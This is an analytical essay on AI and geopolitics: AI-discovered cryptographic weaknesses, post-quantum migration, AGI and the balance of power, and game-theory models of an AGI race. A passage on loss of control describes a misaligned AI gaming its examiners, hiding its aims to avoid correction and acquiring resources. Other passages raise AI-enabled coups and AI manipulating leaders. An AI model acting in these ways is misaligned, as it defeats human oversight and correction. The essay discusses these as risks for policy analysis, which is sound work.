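Anthropic and OpenAI hurried because researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery may have nothing to do with quantum computers. The companies told the US government before disclosing it in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

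The government had already warned the public on 2 December. The NSA and two other agencies said that advances in "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general, posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The same day, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight large technology companies endorsed the government's advice within hours in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

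Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected it to remain a matter for national security agencies, beyond the reach of criminals. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, confirming that his company had also received a briefing.

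Most of the people who maintain the world's encryption had to guess what the private findings were. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understands that the outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. NIST published one short statement, which named no algorithms and did not clearly address the findings. There is no public sign that anyone briefed China or the many smaller states that rely on the same algorithms.

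The secret began to leak anyway. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the hidden discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. Soghoian also reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use even for attacks that are impractical to carry out. Neither account confirms what was discovered, but any warning specific enough to help defenders also helps attackers decide where to look.

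On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It also reported that the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first. Two days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

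OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide who sees such work. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, secrecy gives defenders a few extra months, but a migration takes far longer.

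If an American company made a quantum breakthrough, the news would probably follow a similar path, reaching the NSA first, then close allies and a few large firms, while the public received a warning without details. The secret might last longer, though, because a rival that learned of a working quantum computer would still have to build one, whereas any laboratory with a good enough AI model might rediscover a mathematical weakness. Also, private companies made the December discovery and wanted users to move to safer encryption, which a spy agency would not want.

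### Can each state protect itself?

December's remedy, post-quantum cryptography, required no agreement with China. A state that adopts it protects its future messages from a rival's quantum computer whether or not the rival adopts it too, and without inspecting what the rival is building. In Jervis's terms, it is a defensive measure that other states can easily distinguish from an offensive one. It stops foreign spies from reading the state's messages but gives the state no new way to harm other countries. On this view, governments need shared standards far more than they need arms control.

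Governments need the standards because both ends of a connection must support the same encryption method. A ministry can upgrade its internal network alone, but its messages to a foreign bank are safe only if the bank's computers also support the new method. Large companies can spread a common method quickly. Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people with reputable, automatically updated devices will get it without doing anything.

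States still disagree about whose standard to use. The June order directs the State Department to encourage foreign governments to adopt NIST's algorithms, which Kop and Federici describe as reversing a 2025 retreat from standards diplomacy. They also want the United States to accept European and Japanese certification where the testing is rigorous. If China requires different algorithms at home, companies that trade there will have to support both sets. That would be expensive and could introduce errors, but a single mathematical discovery would be less likely to break encryption worldwide.

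Switching to quantum-resistant encryption cannot protect traffic that an adversary has already recorded. The traffic's owners can only limit the damage by withdrawing exposed agents, changing passwords and redesigning compromised systems. A promise not to decrypt the recordings would have some value, since only their holder can decide not to read them, but it would be almost impossible to verify. An intelligence agency can decrypt traffic without leaving any trace outside the agency, and it can delete one copy of an archive while keeping another.

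Countries that migrate late are an easier problem to solve. In 2024 the White House estimated that migrating American civilian federal systems would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. Poorer governments have smaller networks but also older equipment, fewer specialists and less influence over suppliers. Automatic updates will protect many of their citizens' phones well before anyone replaces their identity cards, tax systems or power-grid controls. Their partners share the risk, because a message from a well-protected foreign ministry is exposed if the embassy that receives it forwards it over an old link. The American order directs diplomats towards "key countries", which may well leave out those that need most help. Money, training and equipment would help them more than a treaty limiting quantum computers.

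Mauritz Kop, the legal scholar who wrote *Before Q-Day* with Federici, has elsewhere proposed international safeguards for quantum technology and AI, under a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The model fits in one respect, because quantum computers depend on a few scarce inputs, such as helium-3 and very powerful refrigerators, several of which have only a handful of suppliers. Inspectors could track these inputs and perhaps locate most large machines.

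Knowing what the machines were doing would be harder. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it, but the same quantum computer can simulate a catalyst or attack an encryption key with no change to its hardware. To rule out code-breaking, inspectors would have to examine the programs that each machine runs, including machines inside intelligence agencies, and no major power is likely to allow that. Safeguards could more realistically cover commercial machines that customers use over the internet. Their operators could check who was using them and refuse to run attacks on encryption. This would stop criminals and states without their own quantum computers from using quantum computers to break codes, but it would not restrain the United States or China.

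## What would artificial general intelligence change?

AGI would by definition do most kinds of cognitive work, so it could affect nearly everything that makes a state powerful. No single defence would counter it, whereas a code-breaking quantum computer would do only one job, and governments can already adopt a defence against that.

By December 2026, the leading AI systems can write software, prove mathematical theorems, find weaknesses in cryptography and work through long projects on a computer with little supervision. A year earlier, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) described a "jagged frontier": AI excelled at problems with plentiful data and checkable answers but struggled with long plans and practical know-how. One model then could automate hours of a junior programmer's work but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Systems have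 improved quickly since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Forecasts of AGI vary widely, partly because researchers define it differently. A few say it already exists. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, predicted in 2025 that AI could do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, did not expect AGI before the 2030s. Negele and colleagues thought it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly sooner.

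### Five ways to gain or lose power

Jacob Stokes's study for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, names five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, military capability, loss of control, and political effects. Any of them could weaken a country as well as strengthen it.

Growth is the broadest of the five changes. A company that has trained an AI system to do an engineer's job can run as many copies as its chips allow, so a country could expand its skilled workforce by building data centres, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. If many of those copies did research, new products and production methods would arrive faster, and the extra income could pay for weapons, foreign aid or more data centres. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least a 50% chance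 that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the survey but notes that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the difficulty of changing organisations is the main limit on AI's effects. AI can make great advances on a well-defined problem such as predicting the shape of a protein, and a new drug may follow soon afterwards. But most large changes require thousands of people to alter what they do each day. Those people have conflicting aims, which more intelligence does not remove, and they know things about their own work that no central planner knows. This is close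 to Ding's point that general-purpose technologies spread slowly, though fewer people would need persuading if AI could run whole firms.

A government could gain more influence over information by using AI to write and target propaganda, or less openly, if people in other countries came to rely on its companies' AI systems for news and advice. *Extreme power concentration* cites a British government study in which AI models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers. CNAS recommends that the United States counter the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AGI compatible with democracy, which suggests that CNAS expects much of the contest for influence to take place in third countries.

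Persuading one person in one conversation is much easier than controlling what a whole society believes, because rivals, companies and political parties would all have persuasive AI too. Fearon considers it fanciful that anyone could use AGI to bring a huge majority round to a single view. He expects more competing accounts of reality and less trust in any of them, as social media has already produced. That would mostly weaken the societies it happened in, probably open ones more than those that censor foreign sources.

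Nuclear weapons aside, the military uses of AGI that Fearon takes most seriously are better targeting and hacking an enemy's computer systems. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and drones helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. The first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might gain a similar advantage. In a war over Taiwan, for instance, faster and more accurate targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific, which Chinese missiles already threaten.

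Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders once several countries had it, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance would make that deadlier. In Jervis's terms, this would ease the security dilemma. Cyberattacks could have a similar effect, since a general who suspects that an enemy has penetrated his systems has less confidence in any complicated plan. But if only one side could find intruders in its own networks while disabling the other's communications, it might have a large advantage for a while, though Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

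Loss of control would harm the country that built the system, and perhaps everyone else. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing out its aims as instructions, and they cannot yet reliably determine its aims by examining the trained system. Misalignment could arise, for example, if a system learned to produce work that looks good to its examiners instead of work that is good. The problem might go unnoticed until the system met a situation that its training had not covered.

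A capable system with the wrong aim would have reason to hide that aim, because its developers would otherwise correct it. It would also have reason to acquire money or computing power, since both help with almost any aim. Loss of control begins when people can no longer correct the system or switch it off. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' work on AGI broadly agreed that such risks could grow as AI gained autonomy and reasoning ability, even if there was no single moment when AGI arrived (FAS, 2026).

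Scholars disagree about how serious the danger of losing control of AI is. Mueller thinks AI is unlikely to take over military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself in the near term, and that this can be avoided. Rendall and colleagues reply in effect that the scale of the harm matters as much as its likelihood. A state that built superintelligence might hope to dominate all others, but if it lost control, the AI could become dominant instead. The faster a country's AI improves, the less time its developers have to test each system before using it to build the next. The rapid progress that would give a country the biggest lead would therefore also make it most likely to lose control.

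Political effects could determine whether a country can use AGI. If AI displaced workers faster than new jobs appeared, a government might face unrest just as it needed public support for data centres and power lines. CNAS recommends programmes to soften AGI's effects on society, at home and abroad, to preserve social cohesion.

Another political risk is that a few people could use AGI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to carry out their orders, and either group can refuse. *Extreme power concentration* points out that armies of drones or robots would shift power from soldiers to whoever controlled the machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could build an AI workforce loyal to one person. Fearon argues that if AGI did confer unlimited power, racing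 to get it first would make little sense, because no safeguard would be strong enough to let citizens trust even their own government with it.

Such upheavals could make a country stronger or weaker abroad, and it is hard to predict which. A dictator with a robot army could be a more dangerous neighbour, while a country divided over unemployment could waste its technical lead.

### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

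Some writers expect AGI to upend the balance of power. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the first country to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar path but treats it as a danger, and proposes that states deter each other from taking it by threatening sabotage. The argument that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage has four premises.

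1. **AI speeds up AI research.** Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run huge numbers of copies day and night. Aschenbrenner expects this to squeeze a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.
2. **A small lead grows.** The leader's better AI makes its research faster still, so a rival a few months behind falls further back.
3. **The lead becomes weapons or defences.** In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with technology decades ahead of Iraq's routed a large army and lost very few soldiers. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive.
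4. **The new weapons or defences cancel rivals' nuclear deterrents.** Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and missile defences might stop whatever survived.

Each premise relies on the ones before it. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have a 24 percent chance of being right. That could fairly be called unlikely, but it is still too high a chance for a defence ministry to ignore.

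### Does AI speed up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.8 times its earlier rate.

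The estimate is very uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst handles the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

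Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that one of them was a sudden jump and the underlying pace had not changed. The faster trend becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included, and a foreign government without spies inside the company would not have seen those.

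Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

AI can automate much of the work of research without speeding it up very much. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, half spent writing code and half running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 11 weeks, and even if the coding becomes instantaneous, it takes 10. Further gains have to come from the experiments, which depend on computing power and on choosing well what to try.

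The two companies' results could both be right, since they measured different things and may use AI differently. Google's position has also shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). This is an executive's description rather than a measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding a month earlier of no significant speed-up, unless things changed quickly.

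Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI the plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and wrote in a personal capacity, judges from METR's assessment that the company has already crossed that threshold.

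A doubling of research speed is still far from a decade of progress in a year. One could lead to the other only if the gains compound. Suppose that each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and that the first takes 12 months to build. If every generation requires the same amount of research, the next takes 6 months, the one after that 3, and an unlimited number would fit into two years. If each generation requires twice as much research as the last, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and every generation takes 12 months.

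Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks eventually slow any such process. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. So the first premise is already partly true, but the rest of the argument depends on runaway acceleration, which is still a forecast.

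### Would a small lead become an arsenal?

Even a moderate acceleration can widen the gap between rivals if only one side has it. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival does not. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress and the rival one, so the gap has grown from 3 months to 15. If the rival speeds up equally, it stays three months behind on the calendar, but each of those months now contains twice as much progress. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the case in which an early lead in AGI becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance instead of a temporary head start.

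A rival could close the gap much faster by theft than by research. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a spy could copy in an afternoon what had cost billions to make. The thief would still need enough chips to run many copies, and chips may be harder to steal. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China develops it first, so it evidently does not think the first country could keep the technology to itself.

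Most weapons also take time to build. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, supply contracts, trained units and thousands of small decisions. He suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to whichever country used AGI to make its arms industry much more efficient, and that success at this would depend more on the country's government and society than on its AI. Factories run by AI and robots might shorten the delay. Cyberweapons need no factory, so they are the most likely way to turn a short lead in AGI into a usable military advantage.

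### Could AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Fearon's main argument concerns the last premise. Before 1945, an attacker had to defeat a country's army before it could destroy its cities. With nuclear missiles, a country losing on the battlefield can still destroy its enemy's cities. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer opponent. Faster economic growth or better tanks would not change this. A state with AGI would have to disarm its rival in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence.

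A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. If there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. At 99.9 percent each, it rises to 82 percent, which still leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one survives to retaliate.

The attacker would also have no good way to learn which of those figures was right. Engineers can test an air traffic system over millions of flights, but nobody can rehearse a nuclear first strike against a real opponent. AGI could run better simulations, but their results would depend on assumptions about the enemy's forces that only a war could check. Fearon argues that this makes it very hard for any leader to be justifiably confident of success, however good the AI.

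The defender can make its nuclear forces harder to find and disable, often at modest cost. It can build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and decide where to send its launchers by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Edward Geist, a RAND analyst whom Fearon cites, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that enough deception may make it impossible for any computer, even a quantum one, to combine the data from so many sensors. If submarines could be found anywhere in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively. A cyberattack on a country's nuclear command would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

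A perfect defence looks harder still. Missiles that change course unpredictably and travel with decoys could overwhelm the defender's sensors. Even if missile defences became nearly perfect, a rival could attack by other routes. Russia, worried about American missile defence, has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that could approach a coast underwater. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities in advance. Drug smugglers get large cargoes across guarded borders, and Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

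Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against today's forces, and that how quickly the defender responded would depend on politics and organisation. Critics can object that the countermeasures he sets against the attacker's future technology have not been built yet. A new class of submarine takes many years, and if AI progress sped up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, the attacker might be ready first. But the attacker's sensors and interceptors also take years to build, and many countermeasures, such as decoys and hiding places, are quicker.

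AGI could also defeat a country without touching its missiles, by manipulating its leaders or the people who operate the weapons. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail anyone it chose, but he objects to this way of arguing. If analysts assume that AGI can do anything physics does not forbid, no policy can protect against it and they have nothing left to discuss.

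Nuclear deterrence also protects only the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and the allies that can count on their help. Fearon's argument doesn't rule out a state with AGI gaining a large advantage over most other states, or winning limited disputes in which neither side would risk nuclear war.

Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that AGI would produce a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, but he does much less to rule out a dangerous period of adjustment. He expects a threatened state to build more weapons and perhaps adopt riskier ways of controlling them. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

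### Weapons for small groups

Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups than about a great power with AGI. One of the problems listed in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, RAND, 2025) is that AGI could "empower nonexperts to develop weapons of mass destruction". The CNAS mechanisms do not fully cover this danger because they concern the balance between two governments, and neither the United States nor China would gain if nonexperts could develop such weapons.

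States that consider using biological or chemical weapons have to think about retaliation and infecting their own people, but a small group that wants mass death may care about neither. Until now, mainly practical difficulties have held such groups back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 it caused no known deaths, partly because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. AI that could plan the work and correct mistakes might remove some of these difficulties, but someone would still have to make and deliver the agent, and experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. AI might also speed up the development of vaccines and antidotes.

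Fearon thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI and biological knowledge to do harm, similar to the interest that led Washington and Moscow to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which few civilians need and inspectors can track. The biological knowledge and AI tools that could help a terrorist are also useful to thousands of hospitals, universities and drug companies, so any controls would have to cover a lot of ordinary science.

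## Why might the prospect of a breakthrough start a race?

A government may race for AGI because it fears what a rival would do with it and knows the rival has the same fear, even if it does not expect AGI to bring world domination. Racing can then be a sensible choice for each government but leave both worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when this happens and what would change it.

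Most of the debate uses two models from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Promises of restraint therefore do little, because a state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure that its rival would not. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint, and races if it does not, so believable promises from both sides are enough to prevent a race.

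### RAND's model of two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the race as a single decision by two identical countries. Each either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. They choose at the same time, so neither knows the other's choice. Exactly one country builds AGI even if both keep to the baseline pace, and their choices affect only which one builds it and how dangerously.

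The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*, all the economic and military benefit it expects. The other receives *B*, because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

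Suppose a country expects its rival to hold back. Racing would raise its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, for an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but would also bring a loss of *c*. If the gain exceeds the loss, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is greater, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Now suppose the country expects its rival to race. It will suffer *c* whether or not it races, so *c* doesn't affect the comparison and racing is always better. Joint racing is therefore stable in both games, however large the danger.

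### A worked example

In this illustrative example, the first state to build AGI gets 100, the second gets 20, and a state that accelerates alone has a 90 percent chance of being first. The example changes one of RAND's rules so that both sides suffer a loss, *C*, only if the first state to build AGI was accelerating.

Two careful states each expect half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60. If *C* is 30, a state that races alone expects 0.9 × (100 − 30) + 0.1 × 20, or 65. The careful state then expects 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (20 − 30), or 1. If both race, each expects 60 − 30, or 30.

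| What the two states do | Payoff if *C* = 30 | Payoff if *C* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races alone | 65 for the racer | 38 for the racer |
| One is left behind | 1 for the careful state | −26 for the careful state |
| Both race | 30 each | 0 each |

At *C* = 30, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival is careful (65 instead of 60) or also races (30 instead of 1). Both therefore race, and each ends up with half of what it would have had if both had been careful.

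At *C* = 60, racing against a careful rival yields a payoff of only 38, so a state that trusts its rival to be careful should hold back. A state without that trust should still race, because if its rival races, racing yields 0 and holding back yields −26. The situation becomes this kind of assurance game once *C* passes about 36, or 32 under RAND's own rule.

The trust a state needs also falls as the danger grows. At *C* = 60, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least 54 percent likely to hold back too. At *C* = 100, a 28 percent chance is enough.

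Greater shared danger thus makes restraint stable between states that trust each other, but it does not end a race that has already begun. If both states are racing at *C* = 60, one that slows down alone sees its payoff fall from 0 to −26. In this example, slowing down while the rival races on would be the better choice only if *C* exceeded 320, more than three times the value of winning. Above that level, the state's one-in-ten chance of building a safe AGI first would matter more than the chance of victory it gave up.

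Reducing the advantage of coming first can remove the incentive to race, just as raising the danger can. If the second state got 60 instead of 20, joint restraint at *C* = 30 would give each state 80 and racing alone would give only 69, so the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. A government that accepted Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage and Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it would therefore have less to fear from coming second and less reason to race.

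Some models rule out any security benefit from pausing alone. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always loses security by this measure, because the formula leaves out the harm a disaster would cause. The justification for this omission is that defeat by a rival seems immediate, while misaligned AI seems a problem for later. Many officials may think this way, but the model's prediction of a race depends on assuming that they do.

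### When the choice comes up repeatedly

Governments can revise their choices every year, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game of many rounds. AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and the game ends when it does. Until then, both countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI. They can also punish each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one of them races, and then both race in every remaining round.

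In the example, whether this threat works depends on the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With *C* = 30 and the interim returns left out, a state that breaks the agreement expects 65 if AGI arrives in that round, before its rival can respond. Otherwise, both states race from then on and it expects 30. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round, cheating is worth 33.5, far less than the 60 from continued restraint. If it is 90 percent, cheating is worth 61.5 and the agreement collapses. The break-even point is about 86 percent.

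The threat of punishment therefore weakens as AGI gets closer. A round is the time a state needs to notice cheating and react, so slow detection weakens the threat just as fast progress does.

The returns countries earn before AGI arrives can encourage either restraint or racing. Abraham and colleagues find that if AGI is far enough off, the grim trigger can sustain restraint as long as joint restraint earns more per round than joint racing. It plausibly does if racing leads to duplicated spending and more accidents. But a country may profit most in the meantime by racing while the other holds back, since the country with the best AI can sell it. Nobody has measured these returns, and the model can be run with any values for them.

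*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a gloomier result. It models the rivalry between the United States and China in stages. In the first, cooperation would produce the fastest economic growth, but each country's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and possible pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Even then, cooperation would mainly support efforts to stop the technology spreading.

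The two RAND studies disagree about whether repetition helps. It generally does when a cheated state can punish the cheater later. But it can do harm when gains from one round make a state stronger in the next, because a state that falls behind may lose the power to punish. The commitment problem is related, because a growing lead also makes the leader's promises harder to believe. If AI leads compound, as the METR findings suggest they might, Root's version is closer to the truth.

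### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many simplifications. Their model assumes that the countries are identical, that AGI is certain to arrive, that acceleration always adds risk, and that one reckless country does as much harm as two. In reality, a hasty country might cause a minor accident, face a public backlash and lose its lead, and the second country might gain from copying the first.

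The assumption that both countries see the same danger matters most. Suppose one government believes *C* is 60 and the other believes it is 30. The less worried government will race whatever its rival does. If the rival knows this, it can expect 0 from racing and −26 from holding back, so it races too. A race also starts if both governments believe *C* is 60 but one wrongly thinks the other believes it is 30.

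Such disagreement is likely because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, even people trying to act responsibly will differ about what is safe. They also think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. The number of decision-makers adds to the problem. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

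### Can a shared catastrophe deter?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a grave danger might not frighten rivals into stopping. Tan considers two states close to AGI, each of which must decide whether to deploy first or wait. If the AI proves uncontrollable, both suffer the same ruin.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10 and has a 60 percent chance of being safe. If it fails, each side loses 200. A state that deploys can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10, or −30. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −0.4 × 200, or −80. So if it thinks its rival will deploy, it tries to deploy first, even though it expects a loss.

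A worse catastrophe would not change the states' choice. If ruin means a loss of 1,000, the two figures become −350 and −400, and deploying is still better by 50, because the larger loss lowers both figures equally. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger loss from ruin widens this region, since AGI would have to be worth more for deploying to break even, but it does not change the point at which states rush to deploy.

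Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace. In the example, waiting would then be worth 0 instead of −80, and a more destructive war would make a first strike less attractive.

The wish to avoid disaster can make the race for AGI worse, because the state that most fears disaster and is most confident in its own engineers has the strongest reason to hurry. If a state thinks its rival's AI would have only a 50 percent chance of being safe, and it values disaster at −200, then waiting is worth −100. If it values disaster at −1,000, waiting is worth −500, and its advantage from deploying first rises from 70 to 150.

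Tan's cancellation assumes that waiting leaves the probability of ruin unchanged. This would be true if the rival would deploy the same system on the same day regardless. But in Tan's own formula, AI becomes safer the longer its developers study it. If a rival under less pressure took more time, and its risk of failure fell from 40 percent to 10 percent, waiting would be worth −20, compared with −30 for deploying. If ruin is valued at −1,000, a fall from 40 percent to just under 35 percent is enough to make waiting the better choice. The size of the catastrophe therefore deters deployment again if one side's restraint makes the other even slightly more careful.

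Tan's result is closer to RAND's than Tan suggests. Tan contrasts the two because Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race, while Tan studies a race under way. But in RAND's model, too, the cost cancels out for any country whose rival is already racing.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. They model a race to superintelligence in which each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give three ranges:

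- If a catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6 times what a safe victory is worth, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above about 8.9 times, each does better to pause even if the other keeps racing.

These figures apply when a small lead almost decides who wins the race. With twice as much uncertainty about the technology, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. It can make sense for a state to pause even if its rival races, because the careful state still has some chance of winning, about 18 percent in the first case, so its restraint makes a catastrophe a little less likely.

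A government that regarded human extinction as possible, and as far worse than defeat, could easily be above the top boundary. But pausing has little downside in this model, because one side still gets superintelligence and the delay harms nobody. The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of researchers' opinions. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

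Roussel and colleagues find that evenly matched rivals are the most likely to race. If one is well ahead, it may pause for safety, giving a less careful rival the chance to catch up by cutting corners. They argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite opinion polls, experts' statements and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence about whether governments will race, because a government can worry more about AI each year and still worry most about coming second.

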